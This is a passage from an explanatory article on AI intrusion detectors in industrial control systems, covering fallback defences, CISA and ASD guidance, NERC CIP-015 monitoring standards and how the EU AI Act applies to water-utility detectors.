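Switching the detector off is safe only if other defences remain. Signatures still catch known attacks, and physical limits work whatever the traffic looks like. If a pump controller rejects any target pressure above 8 bar, an intruder's command for 12 bar fails even though its flow record looks normal. The limit does not stop harmful changes below 8 bar, so it cannot replace the detector.

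An alarm from the detector should not stop a pump by itself. At Alderbrook, the alarm goes to an operator, who checks the maintenance schedule, a separate pressure gauge and, if necessary, the pump. The plant's safety system still acts automatically.

### What official texts ask

The most direct official advice on these questions is the voluntary guidance *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published on 3 December 2025 with agencies from five other countries. It covers AI in plants generally, not only intrusion detectors, but the agencies warn that a model can lose accuracy on data not represented in its initial training data, and that changes to a production process can affect the model's performance.

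The agencies recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. Operators should learn the states in which the system can fail, what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. They should also log inputs and outputs, set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, and limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop.

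The guidance does not specify an acceptable error rate, a measure of shift or a minimum trial length, so the operator must choose all three. The agencies also advise refining models continuously with new plant data. An operator who follows this advice needs the safeguards discussed earlier, because an update can train the detector to classify an attack as normal.

NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a binding standard for the electricity grid, requires operators of the more important grid systems to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity and evaluate what they find. They must also keep the relevant data and protect it from tampering. The standard sets no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate, and it does not require a test on unfamiliar traffic. Operators show compliance with documents such as configuration settings and records of detected events, so a utility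 could comply while using a detector that misses most attacks.

NERC's drafting team deliberately left the choice of technology open and accepts both signatures and anomaly detection. It lists high rates of false alarms before tuning as a known limitation but does not define when tuning is complete.

None of these monitoring duties is enforceable yet. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a second version of the standard on 10 August 2026, which extends monitoring to systems that control electronic and physical access. The first version takes effect at control centres on 1 October 2028. The second replaces it a year later and applies in full from October 2031. Neither version covers a water utility such as Alderbrook.

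The European Union's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must consider the particular setting where a system will operate when they choose training and test data. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment. Both duties are directly relevant to unfamiliar input.

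Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside these rules. Recital 55, which guides interpretation of the Act, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components. A detector that only alerts staff to intruders would fit that description, so its operator would have to decide how to test it. If the same software also shut down pumps when readings became dangerous, it would no longer serve cybersecurity alone, and the exclusion might not apply.

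The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind. A vendor or operator whose detector might count as a safety component should check which date now applies.
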